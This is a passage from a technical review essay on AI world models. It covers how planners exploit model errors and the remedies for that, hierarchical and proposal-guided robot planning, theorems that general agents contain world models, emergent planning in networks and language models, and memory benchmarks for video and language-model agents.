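Exploitation is worse when the model is much less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 equally good plans resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 100 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest-scoring familiar plan will look about 3.2 units better than it is, and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one about 7.4, so the planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan even though it is no better than the rest.

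The success rates above cannot show how often this happens, because a planner may fail either by choosing a plan that the model wrongly scored highly or by never finding a plan with a high score. Researchers would have to compare each chosen plan's predicted score with its actual result to distinguish the two. The 26% for basic gradient descent probably reflects the second kind of failure, since other search methods found much better plans with the same model.

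### How far the remedies work

An ensemble is a set of world models trained separately on the same task. Averaging the scores of five models whose errors are independent would divide the standard deviation of the error by √5, reducing the 3.2σ in the first example to 1.4σ. In practice the errors are only partly independent, because five models trained on the same 62 hours of video will make many of the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those.

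The disagreement between the models is also useful because it tends to be larger for unfamiliar plans. A planner can give each plan an uncertainty penalty of λ times the disagreement. In the example with 100 unfamiliar plans, a λ of just over 2 would be enough to make the planner prefer a familiar one, if the disagreement matches the true size of the errors. But a large penalty also keeps the system close to what it has seen before, which conflicts with the aim of handling new tasks on the first attempt.

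The scoring formulas for V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and LeWAM contain no uncertainty penalty, so their results don't show how well such a penalty would work. Assran and colleagues used a cruder safeguard, limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger ones.

Replanning corrects errors after they have had an effect, and it helps when the plan goes in roughly the right direction. In one test the V-JEPA 2-AC arm had to move 10 centimetres, but the model gave the best score to a movement of about 5. An arm that covers half the remaining distance each time will still get close to the target after a few plans. However, the planner also replanned after every action in the pick-and-place trials with a single goal image, and it failed in all of them.

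A world model can also help detect when replanning is necessary. LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when Maes and colleagues made objects in a simulation suddenly change place. The error rises only after the unexpected event, so a planner can't use it to reject a bad plan in advance.

Learned action proposals reduce exploitation in a different way. A policy trained on recorded behaviour will mostly suggest actions that resemble those in the world model's training data. The planner can then compare far fewer plans. On Push-T, Fu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more than eight candidates. For eight independent errors, the figure of 3.2 falls to 1.4. LeWAM then improves its candidates by gradient search, which could reintroduce exploitation, so the team added a penalty for moving far from the original proposal. The penalty applies only during this search, and the planner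 makes the final choice by predicted distance to the goal alone.

### Planning at two levels

HWM replaces the intermediate images that people supplied for V-JEPA 2-AC with sub-goals the system finds on its own. It has a second predictor that covers longer stretches of time and works with macro-actions, short codes that each stand for a series of movements. On the robot, a macro-action consists of four numbers. The upper planner searches for a sequence of macro-actions that leads to the goal image, and the first latent state along the predicted route becomes the goal for the lower planner. Both levels replan as new camera images arrive.

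| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm: move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5 to 8 squares away | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, goal 9 to 12 squares away | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, goal 13 to 16 squares away | 44% | 83% |

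The second level helps much more on long tasks than on short ones. On Push-T, larger single-level models did not catch up, so extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. The two-level planner also needed up to three times less computation, because it searches through a few macro-actions instead of many small movements. Its remaining failures on the robot came mostly from misjudged depth and near misses, and a coarse sub-goal may not be precise enough for the gripper.

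These results don't settle whether hierarchy is an addition to a world model or part of a good one. HWM adds a predictor as well as a planner, and LeCun's design includes a world model with several levels from the start. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the same kind of upper level to LeWorldModel without changing its latent space. *H-JEPA* (2026), the three-level maze planner from AMI, is closer to LeCun's design because it trains a hierarchical world model from pixels that isn't confined to one latent space. It too outperformed single-level planning with a fraction of the computation.

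### Learned action proposals

Fu and colleagues compared LeWAM with LeWorldModel using its usual sampling search. On contact-rich tasks, in which a robot has to grip, push or place objects, LeWAM raised average success from 28.6% to 89.7%. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it raised success from 10.9% to 46.2%. It also produced plans about 32 times as fast.

The largest gain was on Transport, in which two robot arms pass an object between them. LeWorldModel succeeded in 2.8% of trials, slightly less than the 3.3% for arms that didn't move. LeWAM succeeded in 83.3%. Each time step in Transport requires 14 numbers, so a plan of 25 steps contains 350. A search that samples 300 random plans is unlikely to find one in which both arms do something useful. The score also gives the search almost no guidance if the arms don't touch the object in any of the sampled plans, because the object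 then always ends up in the same place. Fu and colleagues suggest that these difficulties explain the improvement but leave a rigorous test to future work.

It is unclear how much of LeWAM's success comes from planning, because its policy proposes good actions and often succeeds without it. Averaged over four tasks, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials by itself and 91.5% with planning. Planning added 13 percentage points on Push-T and nothing on a single-cube task, which the policy already solved every time. These figures understate the world model's contribution in one respect, because the policy and the world model share an encoder and were trained together. The world model can also support planning without the policy. When sampling search replaced the policy's proposals, success was 84% on Push-T and 86% on the cube task.

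LeWAM's success rate for distant goals averaged 46.2% but varied widely by task. With the goal 100 steps away, it succeeded in 82% of trials with the cube, 56% in a scene with a drawer, a window and buttons, and 43% on Push-T. On Puzzle, where the robot has to press buttons that affect one another, it succeeded in only 3.3%, down from 74% when the goal was 25 steps away.

Two details of the tests limit what can be concluded from these numbers. Besides the goal image, LeWAM receives the number of steps remaining, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. The team also ran the policy without planning when they tested it on real robots. It succeeded in a third of the trials, about as often as two established policies, but those trials did not test how well LeWAM plans outside a simulation.

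Fu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual scoring of the cube task. A trial counted as a success if the cube was in the right place, but in many trials the cube hardly had to move. A robot that did nothing scored 42.7%. They now require the gripper to be in the right place too, which cuts that figure to 2.7%. Older results on the task may include some successes that required no action from the robot.

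### LLM agents with an exact simulator

All of these planners rely on imperfect models. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a perfect one in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They tested nine LLMs that accept images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and playing the box-pushing game Sokoban. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of its surroundings and see the result, so there were no prediction errors to compound or exploit.

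Access to the simulator lowered average success for six of the nine models, left it unchanged for one and raised it by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 had the best results overall but used the simulator in only 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. When the researchers instructed the agents to simulate before every action, average success dropped on all four kinds of task.

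The simulator sometimes helped an LLM agent. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89% with it. More often, agents ran simulations repeatedly without making progress, or misread the results. Some tested only the action they already favoured, although comparing several might have exposed a mistake. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, though this may be partly because they called it more on hard tasks.

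In a second experiment, the agents answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator to show what a change would look like. GPT-5 never used the generator, and accuracy hardly changed for any model. Vague requests produced ambiguous videos, which confused the agents further.

LeCun complains that LLM agents cannot imagine the effects of their actions. Qian and colleagues gave agents that ability, but it was not enough for them to plan well. The agents had an accurate world model and a clear goal but no search procedure, so the LLM had to decide which actions to try, when to stop and what the results meant. An ordinary search program with the same simulated copy of a small Sokoban board could try sequences of moves until the boxes were in place. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and had no special training with the simulator. Newer or specially trained agents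 may use a simulator better, and Qian and colleagues propose such training.

### Which added parts are necessary

Planning always requires an objective, and in the experiments with the four planners, people always supplied it as an image of the finished scene. An image works for putting a cup on a mark, but it is less practical for a request such as clearing the table, which many different final scenes would satisfy. Assran and colleagues expect that robots outside the laboratory will need goals stated in language.

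A planner also needs search, and the quality of the search matters about as much as the quality of the model. On Push-T, switching to a sampling search raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 26% to 96%, while replacing LeWorldModel with PLDM and keeping the sampling search lowered the rate only to 78%.

Hierarchy is unnecessary for reaching a point or for most goals a few seconds away. It becomes important when the goal is distant or the route first leads away from it, though people can supply the intermediate goals instead. Action proposals are optional for simple movements, but on Transport the sampling search achieved nothing without them. They also do the most to reduce the credit the world model deserves, since a good enough policy can make planning almost unnecessary.

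None of the four planners combines a learned hierarchy with learned proposals. Fu and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an upper level that breaks a long task into sub-goals for LeWAM to reach. Puzzle would be a good test because it requires planning several moves ahead to press buttons in the right order. LeWAM almost always fails at Puzzle when the goal is five seconds away.

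## Can a system plan without a separately built world model?

LeCun argues that LLM agents cannot plan because they have no world model. His April 2026 slides for Brown University divide agents into two kinds, named after the psychologists' System 1 and System 2. A System 1 agent goes directly from the state of the world to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and LeCun puts LLM agents in this group. A System 2 agent uses a world model to predict where different actions would lead and searches for a sequence that completes the task. LeCun made a slightly weaker claim when he spoke. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions.

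A planner needs predictions of what its actions would do, almost by definition. But engineers may not have to build the predictor as a separate component. A network trained only to choose good actions might also learn to predict their consequences, using the same weights for both. Researchers call this an implicit world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people can view even a policy as containing one. If LLM agents have implicit world models, they may be able to foresee consequences without a separate component for it.

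People disagreed about this long before LLMs. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of reality, which lets it try out alternatives in advance (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem relevant to this dispute in *General agents contain world models*.

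### What a general agent has to know

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probabilities P, with a limit on the error of each estimate.

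The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal consists of several of these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, *n*. A goal can also include alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

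The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent reaches a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it with probability at least 0.72. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a sticky drawer opens on 70% of pulls, and an observer wants to work out this figure from a robot's behaviour. The robot must pull the drawer ten times, closing it whenever it opens. It can aim for the drawer to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first action shows which it has chosen, for example turning left for "at most" and right for "more than".

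If *k* is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a perfect agent turns right. If *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it turns left. An observer who raises *k* one step at a time sees the agent switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10.

A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely result whenever that result is at least half as likely as the other. It may then choose either result when *k* is 6 or 7, so it may switch at 6, 7 or 8. More pulls improve the estimate, because the share of successes tends to be closer to the true probability over a long series.

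Each pull accounts for two sub-goals, getting back to the closed drawer and producing the required outcome, and the opening choice accounts for one more. Ten pulls therefore make a goal of depth 21. If P̂ is the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.5. At *n* = 101, which corresponds to 50 pulls, the denominator is 90 and the error is at most about 0.075. At *n* = 1,001, the denominator is 900 and the error is at most about 0.024. The table also covers an agent that may do only a tenth as well as the best possible one, and an event that happens once in a hundred tries.

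| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Largest error at *n* = 101 | Largest error at *n* = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Even an agent that often fails must know a lot about its environment if it achieves distant goals at all. But this guarantee is weak for rare events. At depth 101, an error of 0.015 is larger than an event's probability of 0.01, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens, which would be a serious gap if the event were a collision.

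Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error of the recovered world model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average.

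### Agents that care only about the next step

A second theorem covers agents whose goals must all come true right after their first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If pulling is more likely than pushing to open the drawer, it pulls, whether pulling works 5% of the time or 95%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of the transition probabilities from this agent's choices, even if it always chooses the best action.

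Whether a system belongs in this category depends on how far ahead its goals lie, so producing one token at a time doesn't put an LLM in it. An agent that repairs a large program over hundreds of steps is pursuing a distant goal, however short each step is.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. For example, a policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the table, even though an agent using it would look up each action without planning ahead.

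The assumptions about the environment also exclude most places where a robot would work. A kitchen has many possible states, its contents change, and a robot cannot see inside closed cupboards. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as breaking a glass.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original proof's assumptions, one of which is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes allows the agent to choose at random if δ is below 0.5. At a δ of 0.5, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't choose at random, and that the error then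 shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than 1/√*n*.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. He calls this result counterintuitive but explains that it is weaker than it sounds, because his goals refer to the true states, so the agent can reach one without knowing it. After its first choice, the agent can do no better than move at random, and it only has to know which alternative it is more likely to achieve that way. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. He adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

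Richens and colleagues cite LeCun's 2022 paper and see their theorem as a reason to build explicit world models, because a general agent has to learn a world model anyway. But the theorem also weakens LeCun's case against LLM agents. If an LLM agent can reach a wide range of distant goals, it must already contain the knowledge of consequences that he says it lacks. The theorem does not establish whether any existing LLM agent is general enough for this to apply.

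### A network that learned to plan

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses such knowledge. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a network that plays Sokoban, a game that rewards planning because a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out. The network, called DRC, is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit world model. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves.

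DRC has an internal memory laid out like the 8 × 8 board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues searched the part of the memory for each square for two facts about the future: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted both facts far better from the memory than from the board itself.

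Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from the boxes to their targets. The researchers could watch these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the team also altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and edited the memory to indicate that the player would never step on the short one. The player then took the long path in 90% to 99% of the levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% after random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to steer a box onto a longer route and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

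Extra time also improved the plans. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the routes in its memory matched its later actions more accurately. During training, DRC began to solve more levels when given extra time at around the same stage that researchers could first read its plans reliably with probes.

DRC is therefore a counterexample to the claim that planning requires a separately built world model. It learned to search without a simulator, whereas the LLM agents that Qian and colleagues tested had a simulator but no good way to search. According to Bush and colleagues, DRC even outperforms MuZero at this game, although MuZero searches with an explicit learned world model.

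The result may not apply to other systems. A memory shaped like the board suits Sokoban unusually well, and few real tasks take place on a grid. The team also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in language models

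Researchers have also found implicit models in networks that predict sequences. Li and colleagues trained one only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it represented the position on the board. *Before the Choice*, a paper from November 2026, distinguishes knowing the current position from representing the positions that would follow from moves the model doesn't make. A planner needs the second kind of knowledge. The paper credits Ustaomeroglu and colleagues with evidence that language models have this kind of knowledge, because they found that the models keep information about correct continuations they end up not using. That information may come from working out consequences, but it may also reflect general facts about the task, or the probe used to detect it may have learned to reconstruct it.

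Predicting a model's later words from its internal activity doesn't prove that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the coming numbers, but the model needs no plan to produce them. The paper therefore counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word.

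The paper's best earlier example is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed rhyming couplets. Researchers found that the model represented the rhyming word before writing it. When they changed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words before it to fit. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that the representation influencing the rhyme moves to the line break. It also cites a study by Jenner and colleagues that found a chess-playing network looking ahead at future moves.

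*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well the internal activity of a Llama and a Qwen model predicted their later output, and found that it was much less predictive of output further ahead. It became more predictive as the context filled with more of the models' own output. This may explain how an LLM can pursue a long task with little internal planning, since it can write a plan down and reread it at every step.

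Training can extend the planning that a language model does internally. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) had language models project their internal states several steps ahead before choosing a word. This improved their results on puzzles such as Sudoku, which suggests that ordinary next-word training leaves models planning less far ahead than they could. The result gives some support to LeCun's criticism of next-word prediction.

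An LLM can also predict consequences in words, for instance by describing what a web page will show after a click. Developers already use language models this way. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents them as world models for other agents. Such a model fits the definition of a world model, except that its states consist of text. LeCun's claim that LLM agents have no way to imagine effects is therefore too strong. Their predictions may still be unreliable, and Qian and colleagues found that agents often make poor use of foresight even when it is accurate.

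### Models that don't hold together

An implicit model can be good enough for familiar tasks and still be wrong about the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and co-authors trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. As 蒋 summarises the study, the model gave sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to make a detour. It had learned to produce good directions without learning a street map it could use to find another way round a closed road.

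Vafa and three colleagues developed a more general test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They repeatedly fitted a trained model to small artificial datasets that all followed the same rules, then examined how it extended the pattern. A model that has learned the rules should usually extend the data in ways that obey them. Models that could predict planetary orbits failed this test because they did not apply Newton's laws when the team adapted them to related problems.

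The outcome may depend on how a network is built and trained. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues published a follow-up to the orbit study, *From Kepler to Newton*. Its main finding, given in the subtitle, is that inductive biases guide the world models learned by transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some kinds of solution over others.

These failures are consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues. A system that gives good directions only on ordinary trips fails at many other goals, so the theorem doesn't require it to have an accurate map, as it would if the system could also handle every detour. Performance on unfamiliar variations of a task is therefore a better test of an implicit world model than a high score on the task itself.

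LeCun's preferred design, an explicit world model, can also learn shortcuts that work only on familiar data, and the robot planners built on JEPA have to handle the resulting errors. The advantage of an explicit model is that engineers can compare each prediction directly with what happens, whereas they have to infer an implicit model's predictions from its behaviour or from probes.

### What language models could do by late 2026

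The most famous recent achievement of an LLM is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library as having "full confidence" in the proof.

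In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) emphasises that Alpöge guided Claude for months, so some of the planning was his. Even so, Claude contributed so much to the proof that "no reasoning", the description of System 1 agents in LeCun's lecture slides, does not plausibly apply to it. That description was already doubtful in April, when LeCun began the same lecture by acknowledging that AI could win at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

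The proof is weaker evidence on whether LLMs can foresee the effects of their actions. Someone writing a proof in Lean can try a step, see whether the computer accepts it and go back if it doesn't. Trial and error can replace much of the kind of prediction that a robot needs before it picks up a glass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Driving and housework are harder to test in this way because mistakes take time and can do damage.

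ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what LeCun has in mind. It places a system in small, unfamiliar games without explaining the rules, so the system must work out what its actions do. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that version and 100% when ARC Prize tested it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

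At Brown, about a week after the launch, LeCun asked why AI systems could not solve new problems the first time they encountered them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are the clearest evidence that AI systems had begun to do so by the end of the year, at least in small games. The difference between 70.3% and 100% also shows how much the setup around a model can affect its score, so the model's own world knowledge may not fully explain the results.

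General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots in simulation. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had several of them operate a humanoid robot in ten simulated tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That result is hard to explain if the model cannot predict the effects of its actions at all, though it could also have corrected many mistakes as it went along.

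### LeCun's reply

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that language models are good at mathematics and programming because both involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much harder to predict, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself everywhere, and compared this with how quickly teenagers learn to drive. In an interview reported at the end of November, he repeated that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. In *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 杨 (2026) links LeCun's view to a paper in which Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that AI needs simulated physical experience before it writes formulas or code.

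This argument differs from the one about System 1. A system could predict the effects of its actions and still need far too much practice to learn to do so. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't answer this argument, and the humanoid test answers it only in part, because a simulation leaves out much of what makes real kitchens difficult.

The research on implicit world models gives LeCun some support here. DRC needed 250 million moves to become good at Sokoban. A person making one move a second would have to play continuously for almost eight years to make that many, yet people can start planning in Sokoban soon after they learn the rules. A network that has only rewards to learn from may need an enormous amount of experience to discover both the rules and a way to search.

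Systems with explicit world models have not come close to learning as efficiently as the teenager either. V-JEPA 2-AC needed little robot video, but its encoder had already trained on a vast amount of other video, and people still had to supply its intermediate goals. LeCun's case would be much stronger if a planner with a separate world model learned a range of real tasks from less data than a model-free agent or a language model that had seen the same video. The comparison would have to count all of each system's training data, including text.

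## Does persistent memory come with a world model?

A world model supplies some of the memory LeCun asks for. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain general knowledge about how things behave, and that knowledge persists. But it usually stops growing when training ends, so a system that should also remember yesterday's events needs an additional part.

### Four kinds of memory and four places to keep them

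Suppose the delivery cart works in a hospital. Its factual memory would include where the pharmacy is and that glass breaks. Its working memory would hold the details of the current delivery. Its episodic memory would include the lift breaking down on Monday, and its procedural memory would include how to get through a heavy door.

An AI system can keep such information in its weights, a recurrent state, a context window or an external store. A recurrent state is a set of numbers that a network updates with every observation, such as the board-shaped memory of DRC, the Sokoban player. A context window is the stretch of text or images that a model can take in at once. An external store is a database or a folder of files that the system can search and change.

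| Place | What changes it | When the information is lost | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | When later training overwrites it | Behaviour, or internal activity with probes |
| Recurrent state | Every observation | Usually at the end of the episode | Internal activity with probes |
| Context window | New text or images | When the conversation ends or the window is full | The text or images themselves |
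| External store | Writing and editing | When someone deletes it | The entries themselves |

General facts and skills are usually kept in the weights, the current task in a recurrent state or context window, and past events in an external store. But engineers could put a fact such as the pharmacy's location in any of these places, by training it into the weights, including it in every prompt or writing it to a file. Their choice determines how long the cart retains it and how easily someone can correct it when the pharmacy moves.

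### Keeping track of what the camera cannot see

A planner needs some working memory even for a short trip. Suppose the cart's camera shows a linen trolley 6 metres ahead, and then a pillar hides it. After the cart drives 2 metres, the camera shows an empty corridor, but the trolley is 4 metres away. The system can work this out only from the earlier image and the cart's movement since then.

The running summary it needs is called a belief state:

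z(t) = e(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁).

Here the *o*'s and *a*'s are the observations and actions so far, and *e* is a learned function that compresses them. The world model predicts from z(t) instead of from the latest image alone. (This z(t) is different from the latent variable *z* that stands for unpredictable events.)

The belief state also has to change while the trolley is out of sight. Suppose that each second there is a 5% chance that someone wheels it out through a door in the camera's view, and a 5% chance that they use a door outside it. After five seconds, the probability that nobody has moved it is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%. The probability that it left through the hidden door is 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴), or 20.5%. The camera did not record it leaving, so only these two possibilities remain. The probability that the trolley is still there is therefore 0.590/(0.590 + 0.205),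 or about 74%, whereas a stored photograph would give no indication that it might have gone.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that losing track of a hidden obstacle is dangerous because the planner may choose a path that only looks clear. The paper adds that a summary can contain everything the task requires and still omit something that matters for safety. For example, the cart's route to the door may be the same whether a trolley or a person is behind the pillar, but only a person might step out.

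A belief state usually lasts only as long as the episode. If the cart's belief state starts empty every morning, the cart will fail each day to anticipate a trolley that staff park behind the same pillar every night. Engineers could save the belief state in the evening and reload it in the morning. However, a fixed-size belief state has to drop old details to make room for new ones, and training it to predict the next few seconds does little to make it retain last month's events.

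LeCun's 2022 architecture reflects this division by making memory a separate module. His Harvard slides describe perception as "possibly combined with previously-acquired information in memory", and the "large-scale associative memories" he asks for there would also be separate. An associative memory finds an entry by its resemblance to the current situation, so seeing the pillar could retrieve the memory of last night's trolley.

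### Looking away and looking back

Researchers have tested memory most directly in interactive video world models, which generate video while a user steers the camera. These models learn to predict how a scene continues, so the tests show whether learning to predict is enough to make a system remember. However, LeCun doesn't count video generators as world models, and a JEPA might remember better or worse than they do.

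*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests memory with 360 clips in which an object undergoes a physical change while the camera turns away and comes back. Ten models received the first frame and a description, plus the camera path if they accepted one. The main score combines how often the object appears after the camera returns with how confidently a detector recognises it. The best model scored 0.58 out of 1. LTX-Video scored 0.33, partly because it hardly moved the camera, so its memory was barely tested. Models that received the same kind of camera instructions differed widely, and the researchers concluded that developers have to build memory in deliberately.

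In a larger test, *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 23 models to generate 9,600 videos of events that should continue out of sight. In one scene, a cat is about to jump from the floor onto a bed when the camera turns away, so it should be on the bed when the camera returns. The subject left the picture and returned clearly enough to judge in only 2,073 of the videos. In the typical failure, the event resumed from the point where the camera had turned away. Enlarging one model from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score for the returning subject's state from 0.66 to 0.62.

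Some of the models keep a three-dimensional record of the scene, which helps them bring an object back but not update it. One of them, Gen3C, brought the subject back in 73% of its videos. It scored 0.71 when the event moved the subject to a new place and 0.56 when the event changed the subject without moving it, for instance by folding it. A record of the scene cannot contain a change that happened later, so the system has to predict what has probably happened since. That prediction is the main contribution a world model can make to memory.

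*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 260 cases, moving the camera away and back several times. Between the first return and the third, the average score fell by 0.23 for an object's appearance and by 0.22 for a person's identity. HY-WorldPlay, the model with the best memory for unchanging scenes, scored only 0.29 for events, but it started just 31.7% of them and received zero for the rest. It must have averaged about 0.93 on the events it did start, so the overall event score is a poor measure of its memory.

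Their most informative experiment kept one model, LingBot-World-v2, unchanged and varied which earlier frames it could use: all of them, only the recent ones, or the recent ones plus older ones that showed the place now coming into view.

| Measure | All frames | Recent frames | Recent and relevant frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's identity | 0.534 | 0.392 | 0.547 |
| Object's appearance | 0.564 | 0.426 | 0.531 |
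| Final state of an event | 0.592 | 0.600 | 0.675 |
| Seconds per video | 322 | 260 | 263 |

Choosing relevant frames beat using only recent ones on all eleven memory measures, with the same limit on the amount of history. The model was the same each time, so the improvement came from the memory around it.

Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, blames some of the failures on the software that runs these models. The software discards a model's running state after each request on the assumption that it can always recompute the state later, which Lin argues is false for many world models. Saving the state would fix that problem, but not all of the decline over repeated returns. Zhou and colleagues trace part of that decline to models building each new stretch of video on errors in the last. *SceneMemBench* (2026) separates these causes by testing models once with the true earlier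 frames and once with a history they generated themselves.

Some developers now keep the state of the world outside the video model. *WorldRuler* (2026) describes several systems in which an ordinary program records the state of each object and applies the rules for changing it, while the video model only draws the result. The paper's reason for this design is that a system cannot always recover a hidden state from what it has seen.

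### Language-model agents with long memories

At Harvard in 2024, LeCun said that LLMs had "no memory". LLM agents now have external memory, and they use it well on older tests. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports a score of 95.6% on LongMemEval, a test with questions about long chat histories. Its results varied by only 3.4 percentage points across eight language models, so the memory software mattered more than the choice of model.

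*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made the task much harder, with 451 questions about how particular websites work. An agent has to answer them from records of up to about 500 earlier tasks, or 115 million tokens. Without the records, the best language model answered 14.1% correctly. The strongest standard retrieval system reached 48.5%. The best method saved the records as files and had a coding agent search them, and it reached 72.5%. An ordinary coding agent reached 69.3% but took about three minutes per question.

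These agents have persistent memory without a separately built world model, so persistent memory does not require one. A world model's function can instead depend on memory. Some of the questions are about how a website changes after a given action, which is what a world model predicts, and the agents find the answers in their records.

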